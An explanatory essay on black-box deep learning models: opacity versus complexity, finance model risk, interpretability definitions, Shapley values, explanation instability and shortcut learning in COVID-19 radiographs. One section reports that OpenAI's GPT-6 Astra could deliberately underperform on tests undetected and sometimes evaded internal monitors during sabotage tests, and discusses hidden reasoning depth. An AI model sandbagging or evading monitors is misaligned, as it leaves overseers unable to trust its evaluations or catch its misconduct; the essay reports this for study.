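# Black-box deep learning models: how unexplainability bears on hidden failures, concept drift and adversarial attacks

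## The 2021 argument and the background it needs

A black-box model is one whose route from input to output people cannot follow, even when they can inspect its code and every number inside it. Researchers call this property opacity or unexplainability. Deep neural networks are the usual example. Banks use them to price contracts, hospitals to read scans and security firms to flag malicious files. The people responsible can usually check the outputs more easily than they can explain them. People who worry about opacity tend to argue that because nobody can tell how such a model reaches its outputs, its failures are harder to find, the effect of changing data is harder to estimate, the model is more exposed to attack, and these problems can make one another worse.

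Cohen, Snow and Szpruch (2021), in *Black-box model risk in finance*, set out most of this chain for finance. Cambridge University Press published the nearly unchanged text two years later as a handbook chapter, Cohen, Snow and Szpruch (2023), *Black-Box Model Risk in Finance*. (Another "Cohen et al. (2021)", Cohen, Cao and colleagues (2021), *Problems in the deployment of machine-learned models in health care*, is by different people.) The chapter is an overview of which risks machine learning increases and which it reduces, and its general thesis is that machine learning lets a firm trade one source of risk for another. In slides for a talk on the same material, *ML and Model Risk in Finance*, Cohen, Reisinger and colleagues (2021) add that these models are worth having only if they perform better than traditional ones, because they are less explainable.

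### Models, parameters and data

A model here is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Fitting or training the model means choosing parameters that bring the function's outputs close to known answers. *Supervised learning as loss minimization*, a course page from the Swiss technical university EPFL, gives an example small enough to do by hand. It fits a straight line, f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x, to the training points (0, −1), (2, 4) and (2, 3). The loss, which is the squared gap between the line and the points, is smallest at θ₀ = −1 and θ₁ = 2.25. Anyone can read this result, since the output is −1 at x = 0 and rises by 2.25 for each unit of x.

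A deep neural network is a much larger function, but people fit it on the same principle. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function to each sum and passes the results on. The weights are the parameters, and they number in the millions, according to a textbook from Manning. A computer finds good values by gradient descent, which means repeatedly nudging all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After training, no single weight has a meaning comparable to the slope of the line.

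Developers hold some data back from training and test the model on it. A good score shows that the model performs well on new cases from the same distribution. A distribution is how often each combination of inputs and outcomes occurs. The training distribution is the one behind the data used to fit the model, and the test distribution is the one behind the cases on which somebody later judges or uses it. Routine testing relies on the assumption that the two match. Drift, which is any change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, breaks that assumption. A model can also have a hidden failure, which is a systematic error that the routine tests do not reveal.

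### Two meanings of "black box"

The phrase has a second use in security and software testing, where it describes what an observer can do. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as the ability to design inputs, submit them and study the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the intermediate numbers the network computes, its gradients (how the output or the loss responds to small changes) and the ability to train the model further. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly classifies attackers by how much they know. Its white-box attacker also knows the training data, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing, includes source code and training procedure in white-box access but typically not the data.

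All of these definitions describe the observer and can apply to any model. A stranger who downloads a network with all its weights has white-box access to a black-box model. A rival who can only request quotes from a bank's pricing server has black-box access, even if the server runs a one-line formula that the bank's staff fully understand. In finance, opaque models are often also secret, since firms have strong competitive reasons to keep their models private, as Cohen and colleagues point out. Disclosing an opaque model would end the secrecy but would not make the model easier to explain.

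### Pricing an option by formula and by network

The chapter's running example is the pricing and hedging of options. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike, on a set date. The seller needs to know a fair price for the option and how many shares to hold as a hedge, so that gains on the shares offset losses on the option.

The traditional tool is the Black–Scholes formula:

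C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂), with d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)·T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

Here C is the option's price, S the share price, K the strike, T the time left in years, r the interest rate, σ the volatility of the share and N the cumulative normal distribution. The trader has to estimate only σ. With a share price and strike of 100, one year to run, no interest and a volatility of 20%, the formula gives a price of 7.97 and a hedge of N(d₁) = 0.54 shares per option. At a volatility of 21% the price is 8.36. So the trader knows beforehand that misjudging volatility by one percentage point would cost about 0.40 per option.

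Cohen and colleagues stress that the risk of using a neural network in this business depends heavily on how it is used. At one extreme, a bank keeps a handcrafted model that is slow to compute and trains a network to imitate it quickly. They see little added model risk here, because staff can recompute any price with the original model and compare. At the other extreme, there is no underlying formula, and the network learns a complete hedging strategy by trading in a simulated market and being rewarded for good outcomes. Most of the chapter's warnings concern this second use.

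That contrast complicates the link between opacity and undetected failure. The imitating network is no more readable than the trading one, but its errors are easy to find because its output can be checked against an independent right answer, which does not exist for a hedging strategy in future market conditions.

### The comparison with handcrafted models

The chapter condenses its case into a table of four risks. In shortened form:

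| Risk | Handcrafted model | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Few dimensions, easy to calibrate; misses parts of the market's behaviour; tends to underfit | Many dimensions, needs a lot of data; can capture fine detail; tends to overfit |
| Sensitivity | Few parameters and inputs; outputs vary smoothly; effects of bad inputs well understood | Many parameters and inputs; outputs can change sharply; effects of bad inputs vary a lot |
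| Adversarial attacks | Reasonably robust calibration, not susceptible to poisoned data; easy for users to monitor | Susceptible; needs defences, which can be a core part of the model; hard for users to monitor |
| Drift | Economic reasoning built in; few parameters to update, but updating is rarely part of the design | Relies on data patterns that may change; many parameters to update, with possible instability; updating can be part of the design |

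The entries are expert judgements unsupported by measurements, and not all of them favour the handcrafted side. Only a few concern what people can understand or monitor. The rest are about size, flexibility and dependence on data.

Structural risk is the risk of having chosen the wrong kind of model. An analyst who adopts Black–Scholes has chosen its form and can defend the choice. Cohen and colleagues argue that with a network the choice is implicit and follows from the training data, the training algorithm and an architecture that is often chosen ad hoc. Fitting a traditional model usually means solving a problem with a single best answer, whereas many different settings of a network's weights do about equally well. Which settings result depends partly on the random starting values and the randomness that builders inject during training. The tendency to overfit listed in the table comes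 from the same flexibility, since a very flexible function can match accidents in its training data as closely as real patterns.

The authors' most direct statement about opacity concerns sensitivity. They write that because the specification is implicit, modellers and users will often no longer understand how the model has come to fit the data, so it is unclear how anyone can quantify its sensitivity. Taken literally, this is too strong. Software can compute the exact derivative of a network's output with respect to any input, and Casper and colleagues include gradients in white-box access. The claim is more defensible if it means that a derivative describes sensitivity at only one point. The Black–Scholes formula shows how sensitivity behaves over the whole range of inputs, including market conditions nobody has yet seen, whereas a network whose output is barely sensitive to today's inputs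 may be highly sensitive at slightly different ones. A second training run on the same data may also produce a network with different sensitivities, which the first network's derivatives cannot reveal.

The row on attacks rests on a list of twelve examples, and here the chapter's vocabulary is unusually wide. The authors count unintentional failures as adversarial attacks. Six of the twelve have no attacker in them:

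- reward hacking, where training rewards something other than the real goal (a hedging agent trained with badly modelled transaction costs);
- side effects, where a trading strategy disturbs the market it trades in;
- distributional shift, where a pricing model fitted in calm times meets a crisis;
- "natural" adversarial examples, where separately trained pricing models together offer prices that a trader can exploit;
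- common corruptions, such as a halt in trading of a related asset;
- incomplete testing, such as testing on one exchange and deploying on several.

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a taxonomy from Microsoft and Harvard, lists the same six in the same order, but as unintended failures, separately from attacks. The separation matters because failures that involve no attacker are not evidence that opaque models are "more exposed to attack".

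The other six examples do involve an outsider. Somebody plants misleading social-media posts that a pricing model will train on, or posts orders deep in an exchange's order book because the model reacts to them. A counterparty queries a pricing service until it can reconstruct the model, or extracts the private trading data behind it. Somebody uses a pricing service in a way its owner did not intend, or tampers with software the model depends on. The authors describe the examples as hypothetical and "purely illustrative". The list includes only the physical-world variant of the most familiar attack, the slight and deliberate alteration of an input, which Siva Kumar and colleagues put first in their own list. Cohen and colleagues give a better example for finance in the slides, where they call arbitrage a classic adversarial attack. A trader who finds two inconsistent quotes and profits from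 the difference has attacked the model that produced them. The trader needs black-box access but no theory of how the model works, and can do the same to a handcrafted formula.

The chapter's argument about drift has little to do with whether people understand the model. When a market changes, an analyst typically has to update only a few parameters of a handcrafted model, whereas a network with an excess of parameters may need a large change in response to a small change in the data. In one example, machine-learning models for airline pricing became useless during the covid-19 pandemic, and analysts went back to traditional macroeconomic modelling. Another example shows that drift can also affect handcrafted, readable calculations. In the crisis of 2007–08, some standard no-arbitrage relationships between prices broke down because the arbitrage calculations ignored the chance that a trading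 partner would go bankrupt.

### The argument in premises

Cohen and colleagues never lay the argument out in steps. Collected from different parts of the chapter, it runs:

1. Nobody specifies a neural network explicitly. Its form follows from data, training algorithm and architecture, so its makers and users often do not understand how it came to fit.
2. Without that understanding they have no clear way to quantify how sensitive the model is to its inputs, and they have trouble spotting unreasonable relationships inside it.
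3. Markets change, and a model with very many parameters may need a large revision after a small change in the data.
4. Complex models are more exposed to reward hacking, poisoned data and other adversarial problems, and users cannot easily monitor them.
5. Where several of these weaknesses overlap, the risks could compound.

The conclusion is that a firm moving from handcrafted to black-box models takes on risks it needs to understand and quantify, and that it needs more extensive monitoring than before.

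This argument is weaker than the chain of claims people tend to draw from it, in which opacity is the cause at every link. The chapter states opacity as the cause only in premise 2. The reason behind premise 3 is the number of parameters. Premise 4 comes from a sentence saying that complex models are more exposed to adversarial problems and are also "typically less interpretable than simpler models", but the chapter does not derive one trait from the other. Compounding gets a single sentence, which says that a substantial level of compounded risks "could exist" where susceptibilities overlap, with no mechanism or worked case. The authors report no experiment of their own. They draw on other people's results, including comparisons of hedging methods by Ruf and Wang in which simple rules did well against networks, and they spend much of the text on remedies such as building economic constraints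 into a network.

### Frequency, detection and repair

"Riskier" is too vague a word for testing any of these premises, because opacity might make failures more frequent, harder to detect or slower to repair. If failures arise λ times a year, each costs c per day while it lasts, and people take D days to notice it and R more days to fix it, the expected yearly loss is λ·c·(D + R). With four failures a year at 10,000 a day, 20 days to detection and 5 to repair (invented figures), the loss is 1 million. If opacity doubles the time to detection and changes nothing else, the loss is 1.8 million. If it instead doubles the number of failures, the loss is 2 million. These losses are similar, but a firm should spend on monitoring in the first case and on building a different model in the second.

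Opacity can affect how often a network fails only indirectly, by making faults harder to detect. If somebody wrote a complete and readable account of a network without changing its weights, every output would stay the same, so the network would err exactly as often on the same inputs. Its owners might find the errors sooner and correct them faster. Without such an account, builders can release a model with faults that they would otherwise have found and removed, which raises the number of failures.

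The remaining difficulty is that a model people cannot read is usually also large, flexible and fitted to a great many inputs, and any of those traits could cause the trouble. The chapter separates opacity from complexity in one place, where it discusses spurious correlations, such as an accidental link between public sentiment and option prices. Cohen and colleagues say that people have difficulty finding unreasonable relationships within a black-box model, which is an effect of opacity. They also say that more dimensions mean vastly more relationships for the model to pick up, so complexity makes spurious correlations more frequent.

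Cases that separate opacity from complexity are therefore better evidence of which one causes a risk than any number of cases in which a big opaque model failed. One is the linear spam filter, which scores a message by adding up a weight for each feature, so anyone can see why it gave that score. NIST dates adversarial examples against such filters to 2004, years before researchers produced them for deep networks. An example in the other direction is the copula formulas that banks used before 2008 to model many loans defaulting together. These were handcrafted and, according to the chapter, too crude for the job, yet still too large and complex for their users to understand and criticise. A good enough explanation of a model would reduce a risk caused by opacity, but if complexity caused the risk, a firm could have a perfect explanation and still face the whole risk until it built a simpler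 model.

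## What makes a model unexplainable

Keeping opacity apart from complexity takes a definition of opacity that is more than a count of parameters. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, supplies one. He complains that researchers call some models interpretable and others not without fixing what the word means. He then splits transparency, which he treats as the opposite of opacity, into three properties:

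- Simulatability: a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A node in a decision tree might stand for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150.
- Algorithmic transparency: people have guarantees about the training procedure, such as a proof that it will settle on a single solution even for data nobody has seen yet.

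Reasonable time is a matter of judgement, though Lipton thinks the ambiguity spans only several orders of magnitude. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need 116 days without a break to work through a network with a million weights, which is clearly too long. A decision tree with a million leaves is harder to classify. It can need only 20 yes-or-no questions to reach any leaf, so a person can follow each prediction without understanding the whole model. There is also no standard way to measure simulatability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes earlier researchers who asked people to estimate a linear model's output and measured their error. Its own survey instead counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output.

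Decomposability is easier to overrate. Lipton gives the example of a flu risk model that includes vaccination as an input. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Someone may read the weight as the effect of the vaccine when it actually reflects who gets vaccinated.

Later authors have changed the meaning of algorithmic transparency. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies the term to any model whose prediction procedure people can understand, such as one that copies the label of the most similar known case. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) requires the mathematical process from input to output to be fully open to scrutiny. Taken literally, any neural network with published weights would qualify, since its process is a known sequence of sums and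 multiplications. Lipton's version is more useful because it concerns what the next training run will produce, which people often cannot know even when they have all of a network's weights.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the properties as nested, so that a simulatable model always has the other two. That seems wrong under Lipton's definitions. A five-line scorecard whose inputs are named V17 and V203 is simulatable because anybody can add it up, even though nobody can say what the lines mean.

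*Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation* (Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2023), a Bank of England staff working paper, uses the usual definition of a black-box model. In Lipton's terms, such a model lacks simulatability, decomposability or both. Algorithmic transparency matters more for retraining a model than for interpreting one already in use.

### Secrecy and lack of training

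People also call a model opaque when its owner keeps it secret or when they lack the training to read it. Neither obstacle makes a model a black box in the sense used here, and each has its own remedy, which does not fix the other kinds of opacity. An owner can end secrecy by publishing the model. A course in probability is enough to make the Black–Scholes formula readable to someone who has never seen a cumulative normal distribution.

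A credit-scoring model can be secret and still be explainable. Lipton cites a technical report in which FICO, the American credit-scoring company, says it uses logistic regression for its credit models, partly because the method is interpretable. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. FICO's inputs include the average age of a person's accounts, the debt ratio and the number of late payments, each sorted into bands. If a lender keeps the weights secret, a rejected applicant can't see how the score was calculated, but the lender's analyst can recompute it in a minute and see which band lowered it the most.

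Keeping a scorecard secret can therefore hide its mistakes from applicants, journalists and perhaps regulators, but not from its owner. So complaints about undisclosed scoring systems are poor evidence that opacity stops a firm from finding its own model's failures.

### Linear models that fail and networks that nearly pass

Even a linear model, usually the first example analysts give of an interpretable model, can be hard to explain if it has 10,000 correlated inputs. Working out one prediction by hand at ten seconds per input takes about 28 hours, so the model is not simulatable in practice. The correlation harms decomposability more, because very different weights can produce nearly the same predictions. Suppose x₁ is a customer's balance today, x₂ is the balance yesterday, and the two are almost always nearly equal. The models 3x₁, 3x₂ and 10x₁ − 7x₂ then give nearly the same output for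 almost every customer, but yesterday's balance has no effect in the first, a positive effect in the second and a large negative effect in the third. With thousands of correlated inputs, most of the weights may be just as arbitrary.

Lipton calls linear models algorithmically transparent because training provably reaches a unique solution. The solution is unique only when no input is an exact linear combination of the others and there is enough data. Otherwise, infinitely many sets of weights fit equally well, and the modeller has to add a penalty to pick one.

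This model is opaque by Lipton's standards, but unlike in a network, raising one input by one unit while holding the others fixed always changes the output by the same amount, even in conditions nobody has observed. Its user can therefore answer the question about sensitivity that Cohen and colleagues find so hard to answer for networks.

Small networks pose the opposite difficulty, since people can follow their arithmetic but may not be able to interpret it. A network with 23 inputs, one hidden layer of four units and one output has 101 parameters, few enough for a person to simulate it with a calculator. For this reason, Lipton argues that a compact network may be more transparent than a very large linear model or an unwieldy list of rules. But the four hidden units need not correspond to anything people have a word for. Kumar and colleagues write that the features a network constructs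 may mean nothing to humans even when someone extracts them.

A large open-weight network, whose parameters anyone can download, lacks both simulatability and decomposability. Lipton notes in networks' favor that they usually work on raw or lightly processed inputs, which people can understand, whereas a linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs to perform as well. Builders can also make a network somewhat less opaque. Cohen and colleagues mention hybrid pricing models in which a penalty during training encourages the output to move in only one direction as some input rises. This gives the user some reason to expect that property, though the rest of the network remains as hard to read as before.

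### Language models that state their reasons

A large language model fails Lipton's tests by a wide margin, yet its users can ask it why it gave an answer. How far they can trust the reply depends on how the model produces it. Lipton describes an early system in which one model chose moves in a game and a second put the first one's internal state into words. Its builders trained the second model to match explanations that human players had given. Lipton warns that such explanations could sound right without describing how the first model chose its moves. He adds that people, too, may decide by one process and explain by another, and gives the example of university admissions officers who attributed their decisions to "leadership", an explanation that often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

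Current reasoning models also write a chain of thought, which is working text that comes before the answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's models learn through reinforcement learning to refine this thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. The text is part of the computation, because the model takes in its own earlier words when it produces the next ones. In a standard design, any computation too long for a single pass through the layers has to go through the text. A reader therefore sees part of how the model reached its answer, but not the steps that fit inside a single pass.

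Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* sets out a way to estimate a model's opaque serial depth, which is roughly the length of the longest chain of consecutive steps the model can run without putting anything into readable form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the concept in 2026.

A chain of thought is faithful if it reports what determined the answer. A direct test would change something in the question that alters the answer and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. OpenAI's published evidence on GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026, concerns a narrower property called monitorability. According to the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the tests measure the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information when the model misbehaves. OpenAI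 ran them under ordinary conditions and under adversarial ones, in which researchers gave the model an incentive to evade its monitors.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Under adversarial conditions, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. The system card calls the overall decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

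OpenAI cautioned that its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of reasoning concealed in innocent-looking text, and it reported that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

These results show that a chain of thought can become a poorer guide to a model's conduct from one version to the next, but they don't measure how often it is false. A model could disclose every act of sabotage and still misreport why it preferred one medical diagnosis to another. Around the time it launched GPT-5.4, an earlier model, OpenAI said its research had found that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and counted this in favour of monitoring. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that in mid-2025 several OpenAI researchers, including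 Jakub Pachocki, co-signed a paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

The cause of the decrease is disputed. Press reports said that Astra uses recurrent depth, which means it runs the same layers several times before producing the next piece of text. With 60 layers and three passes (invented figures), the model could take 180 steps in a row without writing anything, instead of 60. Pachocki replied that monitoring could become harder, but for reasons that do not depend on the change in architecture, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, points out that reusing layers does not by itself suppress visible reasoning, and that a bigger model of the ordinary kind would also do more of its work out of sight. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent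 architecture?* argues that the hidden depth is limited, because no hidden state builds up over a whole task, but that the design is still a step towards reasoning that people cannot read.

A language model that states its reasons is still a black-box model. Its chain of thought is evidence about how it reached an answer, and developers have to measure the quality of that evidence for each new model.

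### Shapley values

Other explanation methods do not rely on the model's own account. Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players according to what each contributed. A method called SHAP applies them to predictions. The inputs, or features, are the players, and the prediction is the payoff. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |F|! · (n − |F| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(F ∪ {i}) − v(F) ]

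The sum runs over every set F of features that leaves out i. |F| is the number of features in the set, and v(F) is the model's output when only those features are present. Each term is the change in output from adding feature i to the set, multiplied by a weight. The weights make the sum an average of these changes over every order in which the features could be added.

A hypothetical model estimates a customer's risk of default from two features, A and B. It gives 0.10 with neither feature, 0.30 with A alone, 0.20 with B alone and 0.50 with both. Adding A first raises the output from 0.10 to 0.30, a gain of 0.20. Adding it after B raises the output from 0.20 to 0.50, a gain of 0.30. The two orders have equal weight, so the Shapley value of A is the average of these gains, 0.25. For B the gains are 0.10 and 0.20, which average to 0.15. The two Shapley values add up to 0.40, the difference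 between the output with both features and the output with neither.

Efficiency, one of Shapley's four axioms, requires the values to add up in this way. The other three require that a feature contributing nothing gets zero, that features with identical contributions get equal values, and that a feature's value in the sum of two games is the sum of its values in each.

Shapley values still don't separate interactions from individual effects. In the example, A and B together add 0.10 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the formula splits this bonus evenly between them. A second model that gives 0.10, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.50 for the same four cases has no such bonus, but its Shapley values are also 0.25 and 0.15. If B disappears, the first model's estimate falls by 0.20 and the second's by 0.15. An analyst who has only the Shapley values cannot tell which model produced them.

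The number of feature sets that the exact calculation must evaluate also grows quickly, reaching about 8.4 million with 23 features. Most networks cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP replaces an absent feature with a reference value, by default its average. In the credit data that Kumar and colleagues use, customers' sex is coded 1 or 2 and averages 1.60, which matches no customer. They compute their explanations with DeepLIFT SHAP, a fast approximation that traces differences from the reference back through the network layer by layer. They acknowledge that errors can build up along the way and that how best to choose the reference is an open question.

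### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Many models can fit the same data about equally well but differ internally, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. The two-balance example above is a small case. Kumar and colleagues cite a larger one by Dong and Rudin, who examined models that predict reoffending from the data behind COMPAS, a risk score widely used in American courts. Among models of similar quality, those that relied more on race relied less on criminal history.

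In such a case, every explanation could be right about its own model, but one model's explanation doesn't justify a claim about the world, such as that criminal history matters little for reoffending. Explanations can also disagree because the explanation method is noisy, and then some of them are wrong even about their own models. A bank that has to justify one deployed model should worry mainly about noise, while an economist who wants to know why people default should worry about both problems.

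### The Bank of England experiment on credit cards

Kumar and colleagues set out to show the effect in finance, using data on 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan. They trained networks on 80% of the customers and tested them on the rest. The networks differed only in their settings, with 144 combinations of four random seeds (the starting points for the random numbers used in training), two lengths of training, three learning rates, three sizes of hidden layer and two training algorithms. For each pair of networks, they averaged the absolute differences between the predictions and, separately, between the Shapley values. They rescaled both measures so that the most similar pair scored 100 and the least similar 0. They then used regression to estimate how much each difference in settings lowered the score.

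They repeated the exercise with share returns and two types of sequence network, LSTM and GRU. The baseline columns give the regression's estimate for a pair of networks with identical settings. The last two columns give the effect of a different random seed.

| Networks and test period | Baseline, explanations | Baseline, predictions | Seed effect, explanations | Seed effect, predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
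| Credit default | 52.8 | 73.9 | −3.9 | −8.3 |
| Shares, LSTM, before crisis | 59.6 | 86.1 | −6.4 | −3.9 |
| Shares, GRU, before crisis | 52.0 | 85.0 | −8.0 | −1.2 |
| Shares, LSTM, during crisis | 52.9 | 88.9 | −6.4 | −2.5 |
| Shares, GRU, during crisis | 55.3 | 88.8 | −7.4 | −1.1 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude from the baselines that the networks agree on predictions much more than on explanations. The scores don't support this conclusion, because they scaled the two measures separately. Each score shows only where a pair of networks falls between the most and least similar pairs on that measure. Suppose average gaps between predictions run from 0.01 to 0.05 and average gaps between Shapley values from 0.001 to 0.005 (invented figures). A prediction gap of 0.02 then scores 75, while a much smaller Shapley gap of 0.003 scores only 50. A single pair with wildly different predictions would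 also stretch the prediction scale and give all the other pairs high similarity scores.

The baseline also describes a pair of networks that doesn't exist, since the two would have the same settings and the grid contains each combination only once. In the credit data, changing the seed lowered the similarity of predictions by more points than the similarity of explanations, which is the opposite of the paper's message. The share data fit that message better.

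The paper's other evidence does not depend on the scaling. Among the credit networks with test accuracy above 78%, repayment status in the latest month was the most important feature in 34% and the least important in another 34%. But that accuracy threshold is very low, because 77.88% of customers in the data have good credit, and predicting "good credit" for everyone would be right that often. On 6,000 test customers, a network with 78% accuracy gets about seven more right than this rule, and one with 80%, the top of the reported range, gets about 127 more. If a network has learned almost nothing, all its Shapley values are close to zero and their ranking is mostly noise.

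Accuracy is a crude measure on such lopsided data, however, and the networks' average loss of 0.13 suggests that the typical network did learn something about who defaults. Some networks in the set may still have learned little. If the reported loss is the mean squared error on test customers, as the paper's definition suggests, it is lower than the 0.172 that would result from assigning every customer the average default risk of 22.12%.

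The identical shares at the top and the bottom also look odd. Ranking signed values, so that a large negative effect counted as least important, would easily explain them, but Kumar and colleagues do not state whether they ranked signed or absolute values. If they ranked signed values, the finding would be that networks disagree about the direction of repayment status's effect, not that many of them ignore it. They also report this disagreement from the spread of the Shapley values.

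Their benchmark was logistic regression, whose weights hardly changed when they switched between solution methods and the penalties recommended for each. This mostly restates Lipton's point about algorithmic transparency. If a problem has one best answer, different methods should find it, and modest changes of penalty move it only a little. Refitting the regression on different samples of customers would have been a harder test. The inputs include six consecutive monthly bills, which are presumably correlated, so some weights might have varied much more.

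The paper also leaves to later research whether the instability comes from the networks, the SHAP approximation or both. The study used one credit dataset, one set of share prices and one explanation method.

The paper's warning about incentives holds despite most of these objections. A developer with many equally accurate networks can submit the one whose explanation will please the risk committee. Sex was the most important feature in 9% or about 12% of the credit networks (the paper gives both figures), so most of the networks would look more acceptable than those. The submitted network may be a good choice if it really does rely less on sex, but if only the explanation differs, the committee has approved a network it does not understand. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people judged a bail model more favourably when its explanation relied less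 on race and gender.

### Predictions that converge in a crisis

The second experiment used daily returns of 75 companies in the FTSE 100, an index of large British shares. The networks were trained on data from before the financial crisis and tested once on 2005–06 and once on July 2007 to December 2008. Explanations again varied. The housebuilder Barratt was the most important input in 12% of the best-performing networks and the least important in about 31%.

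Kumar and colleagues then drew each set of networks as a graph, with each trained model as a node and a line between any two models whose outputs correlate strongly. A model's degree centrality is the share of the other models it is linked to. For the predictions of LSTM and GRU models combined, the average degree centrality rose from 0.24 before the crisis to 0.59 during it. Kumar and colleagues see this as a danger to financial stability, because firms whose models react alike may trade alike.

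How much of that rise is real depends on how the paper set its cut-off for drawing lines in the graph. Two items were joined by a line if their correlation fell in the top quarter. If the paper set a new cut-off for each period, about a quarter of all pairs qualify by construction and the average has to be near 0.25, as all three figures from before the crisis are. The average could reach 0.59 only if the paper kept the cut-off from the calm period, or if rounding correlations to one decimal place, which it did, created many ties at the threshold. The paper does not make clear which happened. Also, the graph from before the crisis had fewer lines for predictions than for explanations, although the similarity scores for the same period were much higher for predictions.

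Some convergence is still plausible. In a crash, most shares fall together, so models trained on the same history receive similar signals and tend to give similar outputs. Simple models would probably do the same. Kumar and colleagues report no centrality for their linear benchmark, so their result does not link the convergence to opacity.

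## How a model's failures stay hidden

Testing catches many failures without anyone looking inside the model. The difficulty of finding unreasonable relationships in a black-box model therefore matters mainly for failures that tests don't catch.

A hidden failure is a systematic error, one that tends to recur when the input has a particular feature. Random error has no such pattern. For example, two patients with identical records may have different outcomes, and no model given only the records can predict both correctly. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) classes this uncertainty as irreducible, unlike uncertainty that better data or training can remove. A known limitation is also systematic, but the model's owners have found it and can work around it, for instance by not using a model built on adult scans for children. A software bug is a departure from what the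 programmers meant the code to do, whereas a hidden failure can occur even when the code is correct, because training can lower the loss as intended and still produce a model that errs on one class of inputs.

### What an average score conceals

Suppose a model gets 95% of 10,000 test cases right, but only 60% of the cases in one group of 200. That group accounts for 80 of the 500 errors. The other 9,800 cases account for 420, an accuracy of 95.7%. The group lowers the overall score by only 0.7 percentage points, which nobody notices because they don't know what the score would have been without it. At a clinic where half the patients belong to the group, the model's accuracy would be about 78%.

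If the testers have recorded who belongs to the group, they can find the problem quickly, since 200 cases are enough to distinguish 60% accuracy from 95%. Otherwise, the group's 80 errors are mixed in with 420 others.

Rare failures take far more tests to rule out than common ones. If a model fails on each case with probability p, its chance of passing n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so a tester who has seen no failure in n tests can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure.

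This bound covers only the average over all cases. To get the same bound for a group that makes up 2% of cases, the tester needs 30,000 cases from that group, or about 1.5 million drawn at random. The tests must also be independent. ChestX-ray14, a public collection that several of the studies below use, has 112,120 images from only 30,805 patients, and a model's results on images of the same patient will tend to be alike. Finally, the cases must come from the same distribution as those the model will be used on, because more tests won't correct for a mismatch.

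Testing recent language models also relies on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. GPT-6 Astra's ability to underperform undetected is a reason to doubt this.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 radiographs

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not where people use the model. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 scans from hospital A, 300 of them showing a disease, and 1,000 from hospital B, 50 of them showing it. A network that recognises the hospital from the lettering on the scan, and flags every scan from A, catches 300 of the 350 cases without using any sign of disease. It also raises 700 false alarms, so training continues to adjust the network. But because the lettering has already reduced the loss, gradient descent pushes the network less strongly towards fainter signs in the lungs. If the builders test the network on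 held-out scans from the same two hospitals, the lettering still predicts disease and improves the network's score, though it would be useless at a third hospital.

The early networks for detecting COVID-19 in chest radiographs had a more extreme version of this problem. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that many developers had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negatives from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. They rebuilt such a dataset, taking the positives from an online collection of 408 radiographs gathered from journal figures and websites, and the negatives from ChestX-ray14, whose images come from one American hospital. They kept about a tenth of the positives, some 40 images, for testing. Even if a network detected all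 40, its true miss rate could still be about 7%.

DeGrave and colleagues trained a network to detect COVID-19 in chest radiographs. It did well on held-back images from the same sources as its training data, but lost half its predictive performance on radiographs from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers had expected fewer shortcuts in the Spanish data, because the images with and without COVID-19 came from one region, but a network trained on that data also did badly on the first dataset.

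The researchers edited images to see which cues the network used. Radiographs carry a small marker for left or right, and its style differed between the sources. When the researchers swapped the markers of one positive and one negative image, the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. The network can therefore respond very strongly to a marker, but one pair of images is not enough to determine how much of its accuracy depended on markers.

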